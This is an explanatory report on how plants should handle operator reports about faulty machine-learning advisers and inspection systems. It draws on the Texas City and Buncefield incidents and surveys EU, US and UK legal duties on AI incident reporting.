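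The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 shows how much it can matter to check a reading against other measurements. It killed 15 people and injured 180 during the start-up of a distillation tower. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports that about 16 minutes before the explosion, the level instrument showed 7.9 feet of liquid and falling, while the true level was 158 feet. The instrument was not calibrated for the density of the liquid at its operating temperature. A backup alarm failed to sound, so the operator believed the level had indeed dropped, and the sight glass was too dirty to read. Liquid had been flowing into the unit for three hours with none being sent to storage, so comparing the two flows would have exposed the false reading. The control system did not compare them and showed them on separate screens.

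Later versions of the gauging software used at Buncefield could sound an alarm if the level reading stayed still while a tank was filling, but the depot had not upgraded. Neither site used a learned system, but a model given the same readings would have had no better information than the operators.

Retraining the model would be the wrong fix for the column. A model trained on the four faulty days could learn to compensate for a sensor that reads 1.5°C low, and would then waste steam as soon as the technician repaired the sensor. The plant should exclude those days from the training data. Retraining makes sense when the readings are correct and the process has changed.

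Engineers can correct a single mistake in some inspection systems without retraining them. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes a method that lets quality engineers edit the system's stored representation of normal parts after it misclassifies a part. The engineers don't have to wait for a machine-learning specialist, but a mistaken correction also takes effect quickly, so a second person should check each correction.

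Finally, the engineer saves the column's readings as a test case, and the plant runs every new version of the adviser on them before installing it. To pass, the software must withhold its advice when given the faulty readings and recommend about 3.0 when given the corrected top temperature. A few variations, such as a sensor that reads 1°C or 2°C low, make it harder for a new version to pass by luck.

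Test cases have to stay out of the training data, or a pass may only show that the model has memorised them. *WeVisOne-VL* (2026), which describes a model that recognises objects in pictures, keeps a fixed set of examples out of both training and the setting of thresholds for this reason. Someone should also check the expected answers. *Isolating Noisy Labelled Test Cases in Human-in-the-Loop Oracle Learning* (2025) notes that methods which learn from people's verdicts on software tests usually assume those verdicts are always right, and it offers a way to isolate the wrong ones.

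Andrikopoulos (2026), in *Tuning the Stochastic Machine*, argues from his own practice as a systems engineer that an expert's correction to a language-model assistant usually disappears when the session ends, and the same kind of error returns. He recommends recording where each saved correction came from, watching for repeats and removing outdated rules. One of his own controls had begun, unnoticed, to cause the harm he had built it to prevent.

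### Why retraining on overrides can teach a model mistakes

An override log pairs thousands of the system's outputs with human decisions. Developers can use these pairs as training data, but they risk teaching the system errors if they treat every decision as correct. On the column, a developer who counted acceptance as approval would train the next version on more than 300 wrong settings marked as correct.

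Mistaken overrides cause a similar problem in inspection. In the earlier example of 10,000 items with 10 faulty ones, suppose the system flags nine of the faulty items, and an inspector tired of false alarms passes two of them. The log then records those two as sound, along with the one the system missed. If the inspector judges everything else correctly, 99.97% of the labels are right, but 30% of the faulty items are mislabeled. A model trained on this log learns to pass faults like those three. If it then stops flagging them, inspectors no longer get the chance to correct it.

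A test on data from the same log will not expose the problem. In *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025), researchers put the same labelling errors into a model's training data and into the data used to check it. The model appeared to perform well even with 25% of the labels wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that training general-purpose AI can amplify even slight flaws in human feedback.

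A more cautious approach is to treat an override only as evidence against the system's output. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (2025) describes robots that use the moments just before a person stepped in as examples of what to avoid. This method doesn't require the person's own action to be ideal, but the robot will still learn the wrong lesson if the person stepped in needlessly.

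The most reliable method is to investigate before changing a label. When the model disagrees with a label in *WeVisOne-VL*, the developers review the label and correct it only if the review finds it wrong. A plant can check disputed labels against laboratory results, dismantled parts or a second inspector's judgment. It should review the outputs that operators override and a random sample of those they accept.

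### Replying to the reporter and the other shifts

The reporter should hear within the shift that someone has the report, and should later hear what the investigation found. For the column, the final reply might read: "You were right about the gap. The top sensor was reading 1.5°C low after the shutdown. We have refitted it, tested the 72°C alarm and added a check that stops the advice if the thermometer readings disagree. We will restart the adviser on Thursday. Tell us if the gap looks wrong again." The reply should include that last request because the operator will see a recurrence before the engineer does.

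The other crews accepted the same advice, so they need the same information. A handover note can cover the current restriction, but a short briefing should explain what the fault looked like. At Buncefield, supervisors tried to allow 15 minutes for handover, although they were not paid for the time. The handover form recorded the situation at the end of the shift rather than events during it, so it could easily omit a gauge that had stuck and recovered.

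Lessons may not spread even within one company. AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists, summarised a Chemical Safety Board report on a fire at another BP refinery. The Board found that the refinery had not learned from Texas City or from a 2019 incident at its own site.

Many people who report incidents get no feedback. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a review of England's health service, cites a survey in which only 28% of staff who had filed incident reports had received feedback on the action taken, 33% felt that the main problem had been resolved, and 60% had seen similar incidents happen again. In *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, 31.3% of health workers said that a lack of feedback discouraged them from reporting. Yamamoto and colleagues add that workers may think their company did nothing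 if it fixes a problem without involving them, so such a repair can discourage them almost as much as no repair.

It is less certain that replies lead to more reports. Trainee doctors in *Increasing Patient Safety Event Reporting Among Pediatric Residents* filed an average of 0.6 reports a month at first. The hospital then added one measure after another:

| Measure added | Reports per month |
|---|---|
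| More education | 5.8 |
| Involvement of senior leaders | 8.8 |
| Feedback to reporters | 12.3 |
| Payment | 16.6 |

The differences between successive steps were not statistically significant, and each step built on the previous ones, so the figures can't isolate the effect of feedback. *The association between attendings' feedback and residents' reporting of near-misses* found that trainees who rated their supervisors' feedback more highly reported more near misses, but this association appeared only after statistical adjustment.

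*Impact of information letters on the reporting rate of adverse drug reactions* (Johansson, Hägg and Wallerstedt, 2011) describes a randomised trial in 151 Swedish primary care units. Half the units received three one-page letters during the year, each with a recent case and instructions on what to report. These units sent an average of 1.0 reports each, compared with 0.7 in the other half, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). But they sent 37 reports of the kinds that Swedish rules call for, compared with 15 from the other half (p = 0.048). The trial had only a 17% chance of detecting a difference in the number of reports, and only 29% of the staff in the first group who answered a questionnaire remembered receiving a letter. The letters also contained only general information, so the trial gives little evidence about the effect of personal replies.

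No comparable trial with factory operators seems to exist. Pereira and colleagues found that the manufacturing research they reviewed included few systems that let workers respond to automated decisions about their tasks. A plant still has good reason to reply to a report, because the person who made it can point out a wrong diagnosis.

### What the number of reports means

If reports about a system double, the system may have become worse or operators may have become more willing to report. *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting* describes an increase of the second kind. A medical centre used posters, lectures, online training and reminders to encourage staff to report side effects of drugs. Reporting rose to 74 times the level in the comparison group, then gradually declined.

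A manager who sets a target for fewer reports will probably get fewer, whether or not the system improves. It is more useful to compare reports with a second source, such as software that looks for disagreements between instruments, provided someone reads its output. At Texas City, computer records showed that only one of the tower's last 19 start-ups had kept both level and pressure within their proper ranges. Engineers and supervisors said they were unaware of this, and nobody had investigated the previous 18.

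Two sources together can also give an estimate of what both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. Suppose that in one year operators report 30 anomalies, automatic monitoring finds 40, and 12 appear in both lists. Monitoring found 12 of the operators' 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all anomalies, the total is 40 / 0.4 = 100. As a formula:

estimated total = (found by operators × found by monitoring) / found by both = 30 × 40 / 12 = 100

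The two lists contain 30 + 40 − 12 = 58 different anomalies out of an estimated total of 100, so an estimated 42 were never seen. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance alone gives the total a 95% range of roughly 65 to 130.

The main assumption is independence, meaning monitoring is as likely to find an anomaly that operators reported as one they did not report. Both lists must also cover the same systems and period, and someone has to match their entries correctly.

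Independence rarely holds, because some anomalies are easy for everyone to notice. Suppose the true total is 140, made up of 40 obvious anomalies and 100 subtle ones:

| | Obvious (40) | Subtle (100) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by operators | 20 (50%) | 10 (10%) | 30 |
| Found by monitoring | 20 (50%) | 20 (20%) | 40 |
| Found by both | 10 | 2 | 12 |

The lists look the same as before and the formula still gives 100, but 82 anomalies have gone unseen instead of 42. Obvious anomalies appear in both lists so often that coverage looks better than it is. When this is the main departure from independence, the estimate of 100 is too low.

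The estimate can also be too high. If operators don't bother to report anomalies the software has already flagged, fewer will appear in both lists. With six in both lists instead of 12, the estimate would double to 200.

### Planted test faults

A plant can measure detection more directly by introducing faults on purpose and counting how many of them operators report. It should do this only where a missed fault can't hurt anyone or reach a customer. An inspection line can use the marked defective parts suggested earlier, as long as someone removes them afterwards. On the column, the software could display a false reflux recommendation of 2.8. If the operator accepted it, the software would leave the real reflux unchanged and reveal the test. The true readings should stay on the screen, and no test should touch a live alarm or trip. Tests of closed-loop control should be run on a simulator.

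*Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (Arweiler, Jungjohann and colleagues, 2025) describes 119 experiments on a glass distillation column with a two-litre boiler. Many included deliberate faults, such as sensor noise and drift. In one run, a fault in the cooling water supply left the boiler dry, and the team had to shut the column down. The same fault could be dangerous on a production column.

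A simulator removes that risk. *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset* (2026) reproduces the laboratory column's experiments, including the planted faults. But good results on a simulator may not carry over to a plant. Arweiler and colleagues found that fault-detection software gave excellent results on simulated data from a different process but very poor ones in preliminary tests on their own column.

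Their experiments also show that a plant should measure an operator's response time from the first visible sign of a fault. Nobody can notice a fault before it affects a reading, a period they call the blind phase. In one run, they raised the pressure setting at 14:55:05, and the first sign appeared 26 seconds later.

Estimates from these tests will be rough because the numbers will be small. If operators report six of 20 planted faults, the detection rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 54%. At that rate, the 30 anomalies that operators reported imply a total of 100, but the total could be anywhere from about 55 to 250. Planted faults may also be easier to notice than real ones. Operators should know that tests take place, but not when, and managers should see results only for the whole group. The software must label the test records so that nobody uses them for training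 later.

### Time to closure

The last measure is how long reports stay open. A plant should count a report as closed only when it has confirmed the cause, tested the correction and replied to the reporter. At Texas City, maintenance staff could close a job in the computer system even if nobody had done the work, and the system produced no reports showing which equipment needed frequent repair.

The average time to close a report can hide the worst cases because it leaves out reports that are still open. If a plant closes eight reports in two days each and leaves two open for three months, the average is two days. Managers should therefore also see the age of the oldest open report and how much harm the problem could cause.

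Judging repairs by speed can also reward superficial ones, so the plant needs to count how often a fault returns after closure. At Buncefield, supervisors could free the stuck gauge quickly, and their work might have looked excellent if measured only by time to closure, but the gauge failed again 13 times.

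## Legal duties and reporting beyond the plant

The new check on the column's two thermometers protects only one plant. At any other plant that runs the same reflux adviser, the model still relies on the top temperature sensor without checking it against another reading, and sooner or later a technician will refit one of those sensors badly. The vendor usually knows which plants use the adviser, and can change the model for all of them.

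The vendor can also see a pattern that no single plant can. Suppose 40 plants use the adviser, and each has this kind of fault about once every two years, at random. One plant has only a 9% chance of seeing it twice in the same year, so most will treat it as a one-off. Across the 40 plants, there are about 20 cases a year. Even if operators report only one case in five, and plants pass on half of those reports, the vendor has a 59% chance of receiving at least two in a year.

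Pooling reports is harder when plants retrain their own models. Two sites that bought the same product may now run models that behave differently. A report to the vendor should therefore give the version the vendor supplied and the date of the last local retraining.

### What stops reports from leaving the plant

Process data can contain trade secrets. Feed rates, temperatures and reflux ratios together could show a competitor how much a plant makes and how. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that if a vendor uses such data to train or update a model, traces may remain in the model much longer than the plant would otherwise have kept the data accessible. They suggest a data usage policy that covers where the data are stored and how they are transferred.

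A plant can often describe a fault without revealing its recipe. For the column, it could write: "In version 4.2, a top temperature reading 1.5°C too low cut the recommended reflux by about 7% over four days. No out-of-range warning appeared. A second thermometer showed the discrepancy." This report omits the feed rate, product and absolute temperature, but the vendor can still reproduce the fault on a simulator.

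Liability can also discourage reporting. A written report is evidence that the plant knew of a fault on a certain date, and a written warning to customers is evidence that the vendor knew, so lawyers on either side may prefer a phone call. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and can make a manufacturer liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety. The directive compensates individuals, for example for injuries, so the contract between plant and vendor still governs losses such as a tank of off-spec product. The directive may make vendors more careful about what they put in writing, but it also gives them more reason to find dangerous faults early.

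Contracts can block reports more directly. A confidentiality clause may forbid a plant from discussing the system's performance with other customers. Many plants buy through an integrator, a company that combines several suppliers' products into one system, and a report may stop at the integrator's help desk. The plant has the most power to change these terms before it signs.

### The joint guidance on operational technology

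In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC published guidance on AI in operational technology with other American agencies and partners from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for owners of critical infrastructure and has no legal force of its own, but a plant can write much of it into a contract.

CISA and ASD's ACSC want vendors to announce security flaws and to tell customers when they find an indication that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. "Indication" is a low threshold, which suits intermittent faults because the vendor doesn't have to prove a fault before warning customers. The contract that lets a plant disable AI features should also require the vendor to give explicit details of those features.

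The agencies' thresholds for returning to non-AI systems work only if the plant sets them on a measurement that reveals the fault. On the column, a limit on the gap between the thermometers would have switched the adviser off on the first shift, but a limit on the recommended reflux ratio would have missed the problem because 2.8 was an ordinary value.

The agencies advise plants to catch errors by training teams to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses, and by comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real events. They also judge that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

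The guidance contains much less about what happens after a worker notices something. It recommends regular meetings at which vendors, managers and operators discuss results and concerns. However, its sections on governance, testing and oversight describe no channel for a worker's own report, no protection for the person who makes one and no duty to reply. Its vendor notices also go only from vendor to plant. A vendor can't warn customers about wrong advice it has never heard of, so a contract should cover reports in both directions.

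### Which industrial systems the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union has made some of this reporting compulsory, but only for systems that its AI Act classifies as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the main duties and change which systems they cover.

An industrial system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act because the Act lists its use, or because it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under certain other EU laws. The listed uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The products include pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, both common in chemical plants.

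Much therefore depends on the meaning of "safety component". A component qualifies in either of two ways:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

The European Parliament and Council explain that a system meant only for performance optimisation, automation, user assistance or quality control unrelated to safety does not meet the purpose condition. This would exclude a camera used to find scratches. It would also exclude the reflux adviser, which is meant to save steam, unless its failure could endanger someone.

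Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an optimiser can be a safety component even if it has no safety purpose. For example, software that improves combustion in a household gas appliance is a safety component if its failure could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. The draft counts drift, false alarms and missed detections as possible malfunctions, but doesn't count purely financial loss as endangerment. On that reading, an advisory system might be a safety component if it could push a pressure vessel beyond its limits, but not if it can only spoil a tank of product.

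The Commission's draft is narrower for infrastructure. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and the organisation using it must be designated a "critical entity" by its government. The same software in a smaller, undesignated waterworks would fall outside this category.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples, some of which appear here beside cases from other parts of the law:

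| System | Probable status |
|---|---|
| AI used as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | High-risk |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdown | High-risk |
| Predictive maintenance for a gas pipeline with independent safety systems | Not high-risk |
| Outage warnings to a grid control centre | Not high-risk |
| Software that evaluates individual workers' performance | High-risk, as a listed use in employment |
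| Reflux adviser whose errors can only waste steam or spoil product | Not high-risk |

Another of the Commission's examples is a system that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check. The Commission places it outside the high-risk category because it only enriches the operator's decision. The high-risk grid system also supports human decisions, so the two are hard to tell apart. The Commission apparently gives weight to how critical the decision is, but a plant would struggle to apply that distinction.

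The case for the exclusions also depends on people and other safeguards catching the errors. The Commission notes that a false outage warning does not cause an outage. It says less about missed warnings, when operators may assume that nothing is wrong because the system has not alerted them.

### What the Act requires of plants and vendors

For a high-risk system, the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the plant these main duties:

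- Follow the instructions for use, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- Monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the vendor, which has its own duty to monitor systems in use.
- If use according to the instructions may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, inform the vendor or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use.
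- After a serious incident, immediately inform the vendor first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.
- Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as the plant controls them.
- Inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system at the workplace.

The duty to suspend comes closest to covering an anomaly report, because it can apply even if no one has been hurt. However, it depends on the plant having followed the instructions. A plant that ran the system outside its written operating range might argue that the duty to suspend did not apply, but it would have broken the duty to follow the instructions.

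Six months of logs may not be enough to investigate seasonal faults, because an engineer looking into odd behaviour in January may need the previous January's readings. The article does not give workers a reporting form or a right to a reply. The law requires the plant to act on what it knows, but leaves it to the plant to make sure that what operators know reaches someone who can act.

The vendor's duties after a serious incident are stricter. The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the vendor to report to the authorities as soon as it establishes a link between the incident and the AI system, or a reasonable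 likelihood of one. The report is normally due at the latest 15 days after the vendor or, where applicable, the plant becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of infrastructure. The vendor may send an incomplete report first.

If the deadline is two days, a report left in a shift log over a weekend could use up all of that time. The article doesn't settle whether a plant becomes aware of an incident when an operator notices it or only when a manager reads about it, so careful managers will assume it is when the operator notices.

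The vendor must also investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Retraining the model quickly could therefore cause legal trouble as well as destroy evidence. Keeping an untouched copy of the model version involved would help avoid both problems.

The column incident would not meet this definition, since it injured nobody and spoiled a limited amount of product. Most near misses would not meet it either. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system that helps authorities find harmful patterns, but authorities that receive only cases of serious harm will find those patterns late.

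The guidance is also late. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced the draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025, and companies had until 7 November to comment. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* said a final version was expected to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one. The classification guidelines were also still in draft in September 2026.

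### When the duties begin

The duties in Article 26 don't yet apply to plants. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including critical infrastructure and the management of workers, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. They cited delays in producing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that will assess systems.

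The amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not Article 73, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Until those rules apply, Article 73 appears to have no industrial systems to cover.

Many systems will be exempt from the duties even after those dates. The Act will apply to a privately used high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council extend this exemption to later copies, so a vendor that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model under the old rules as long as the design stays the same. A plant that buys a system in 2030 may therefore have to ask when the vendor sold the first unit of that model.

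This exemption is harder to apply to retrained models because neither the amended article nor its accompanying explanation mentions retraining. A vendor could argue that a model retrained on new data has the same design, although its advice may differ. This ambiguity matters most in plants whose models change every few weeks.

Vendors and plants must already take measures to support "AI literacy" among staff who work with any AI system, including ordinary advisory systems, taking account of the staff's knowledge and the setting. The 2026 amendment softened this duty and states that nobody has to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. Practice sessions with staged failures would be a sensible way to meet the duty, but a plant could probably comply with something much less useful.

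### Machinery under separate rules

Presses, packaging lines and industrial robots are all machinery, so the Act's treatment of machinery affects many learned systems in factories. The original Act would have applied its full set of duties to high-risk systems in machinery. The 2026 amendment moves machinery to Section B of the Act's first annex. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that, for products in Section B, the Act relies on the laws of each sector to adopt its requirements. Articles 26 and 73 therefore do not apply directly to an AI safety component in a machine.

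Trade unions objected that the change would weaken workers' protection, but the European Parliament and Council responded to concerns that manufacturers would have to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules for one machine. They instructed the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts and that Parliament or the Council can block. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

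The delegated acts must reflect the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, which include logging and human oversight, so manufacturers will have to design machines that people can oversee. The acts must also reflect the articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. That list omits Article 26, so the Commission need not require factories to appoint competent overseers, suspend a risky system or inform workers' representatives about it.

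This gives the unions' objection some force, but general EU law already obliges employers to provide safe work equipment and to consult workers about the safety effects of new technology. It doesn't specifically require employers to tell the vendor when a learned system behaves wrongly. The Commission could encourage such reports through the rules on monitoring after sale, because a manufacturer can't monitor machines well without information from the factories that use them.

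The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. It requires an outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This phrase is a better fit for a model that keeps learning in use than for one whose training ended before delivery. Control systems with such behaviour must allow people to correct the machine at all times. They must also record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for one year, twice the minimum period in the AI Act. The records are meant to show the authorities that the machine complies with the law, so a factory that wants to use them to investigate anomalies should secure access in its contract.

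### The United States and Britain

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, has no rule specific to AI, but its general rules still apply. Employers must keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. They must report a work-related death within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. Because the reporting duties depend on the injury, a report may never mention that a learned system contributed to it.

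Plants that hold large amounts of hazardous chemicals must follow a stricter rule, which OSHA adopted in 1992. They must start investigating within 48 hours of any incident that caused a catastrophic release or could reasonably have caused one, and must review the findings with the workers whose jobs the findings affect. This covers serious near misses, which the AI Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out. The rule also requires plants to review safety before they change process technology, and to train the operators affected. A new version of a model that controls a reactor could well count as such a change. The plant keeps the investigation report, but the rule doesn't require it to send the vendor a copy.

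British nuclear regulation emphasizes the operator's role more. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regards operators who work with AI as the AI's supervisors. A company licensed to run a nuclear site must justify the site's safety in writing and have arrangements to notify, record, investigate and report incidents, whatever technology is involved. In 2024 ONR and its American and Canadian counterparts published a joint paper that related the care an AI system needs to how autonomous it is and the consequences of its failure.

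A company that relies on operators to supervise the system has to show that they can do so. They need independent readings, time to act and enough practice to run the process without the system. The experiments on complacency suggest that putting a competent person in front of a screen is not enough. Still, this approach avoids a weakness of the EU's classification, because the company must consider what a wrong output could do at its own site, even if the vendor sold the software only to save energy.

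### Shared incident databases

A shared database could help where a vendor doesn't recognise a pattern or doesn't tell its customers about one. In 2024 Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed a national system for reporting AI incidents. Organisations would have to report certain incidents and could volunteer others, and members of the public could also submit reports.

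For factories, voluntary reporting matters most. The authorities would learn of an explosion or a serious injury through mandatory reporting, but the reflux fault would appear in the database only if the plant or an operator volunteered it. Members of the public seldom see inside a plant, although a customer might report a batch of bad connectors. A worker who reported as a member of the public could bypass an unresponsive employer, but would need legal protection as a whistleblower.

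The EU's new reporting tools can easily leave such a worker without a clear place to report. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes two tools run by the Commission's AI Office. The complaints form requires senders to identify themselves. The whistleblower tool allows anonymity, but is for people professionally connected to vendors the Office supervises. The amended Act leaves regulated products and critical infrastructure to national authorities, so most plant operators would have to find the right office in their own country.

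Industry already has a public database, eMARS, that combines compulsory and voluntary reports of chemical accidents. Under EU law on major chemical hazards, member states must send the Commission details of accidents above set thresholds, and they may add near misses that offer useful technical lessons. eMARS has gathered more than 1,000 reports since the 1980s, or roughly 25 a year across all reporting countries. That is enough to study how disasters happen, but far too few to find a weakness in one version of one model. Public databases of AI incidents draw heavily on news coverage, which leaves out anomalies such as a reflux ratio of 2.8.

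A useful database for learned systems would have to accept reports of small events and record the vendor, product, model version and number of sites using each product. Twelve reports about a product used at 400 sites amount to 0.03 per site, while three reports about a product used at ten sites amount to 0.3 per site, ten times the rate. The higher rate might come from plants that encourage reporting, so an analyst should use such figures to decide which product to examine first, not to rank vendors by safety.

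Voluntary and mandatory reports should go to different bodies, since Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both learning and accountability. A body that cannot punish could receive reports of near misses, remove details that identify the plant or the operator, and send the technical facts to the vendor at once. If the vendor did not respond within an agreed time, that body could warn the other plants itself. It could issue that warning only if plants had refused, when they bought the system, to sign a clause keeping its faults confidential.
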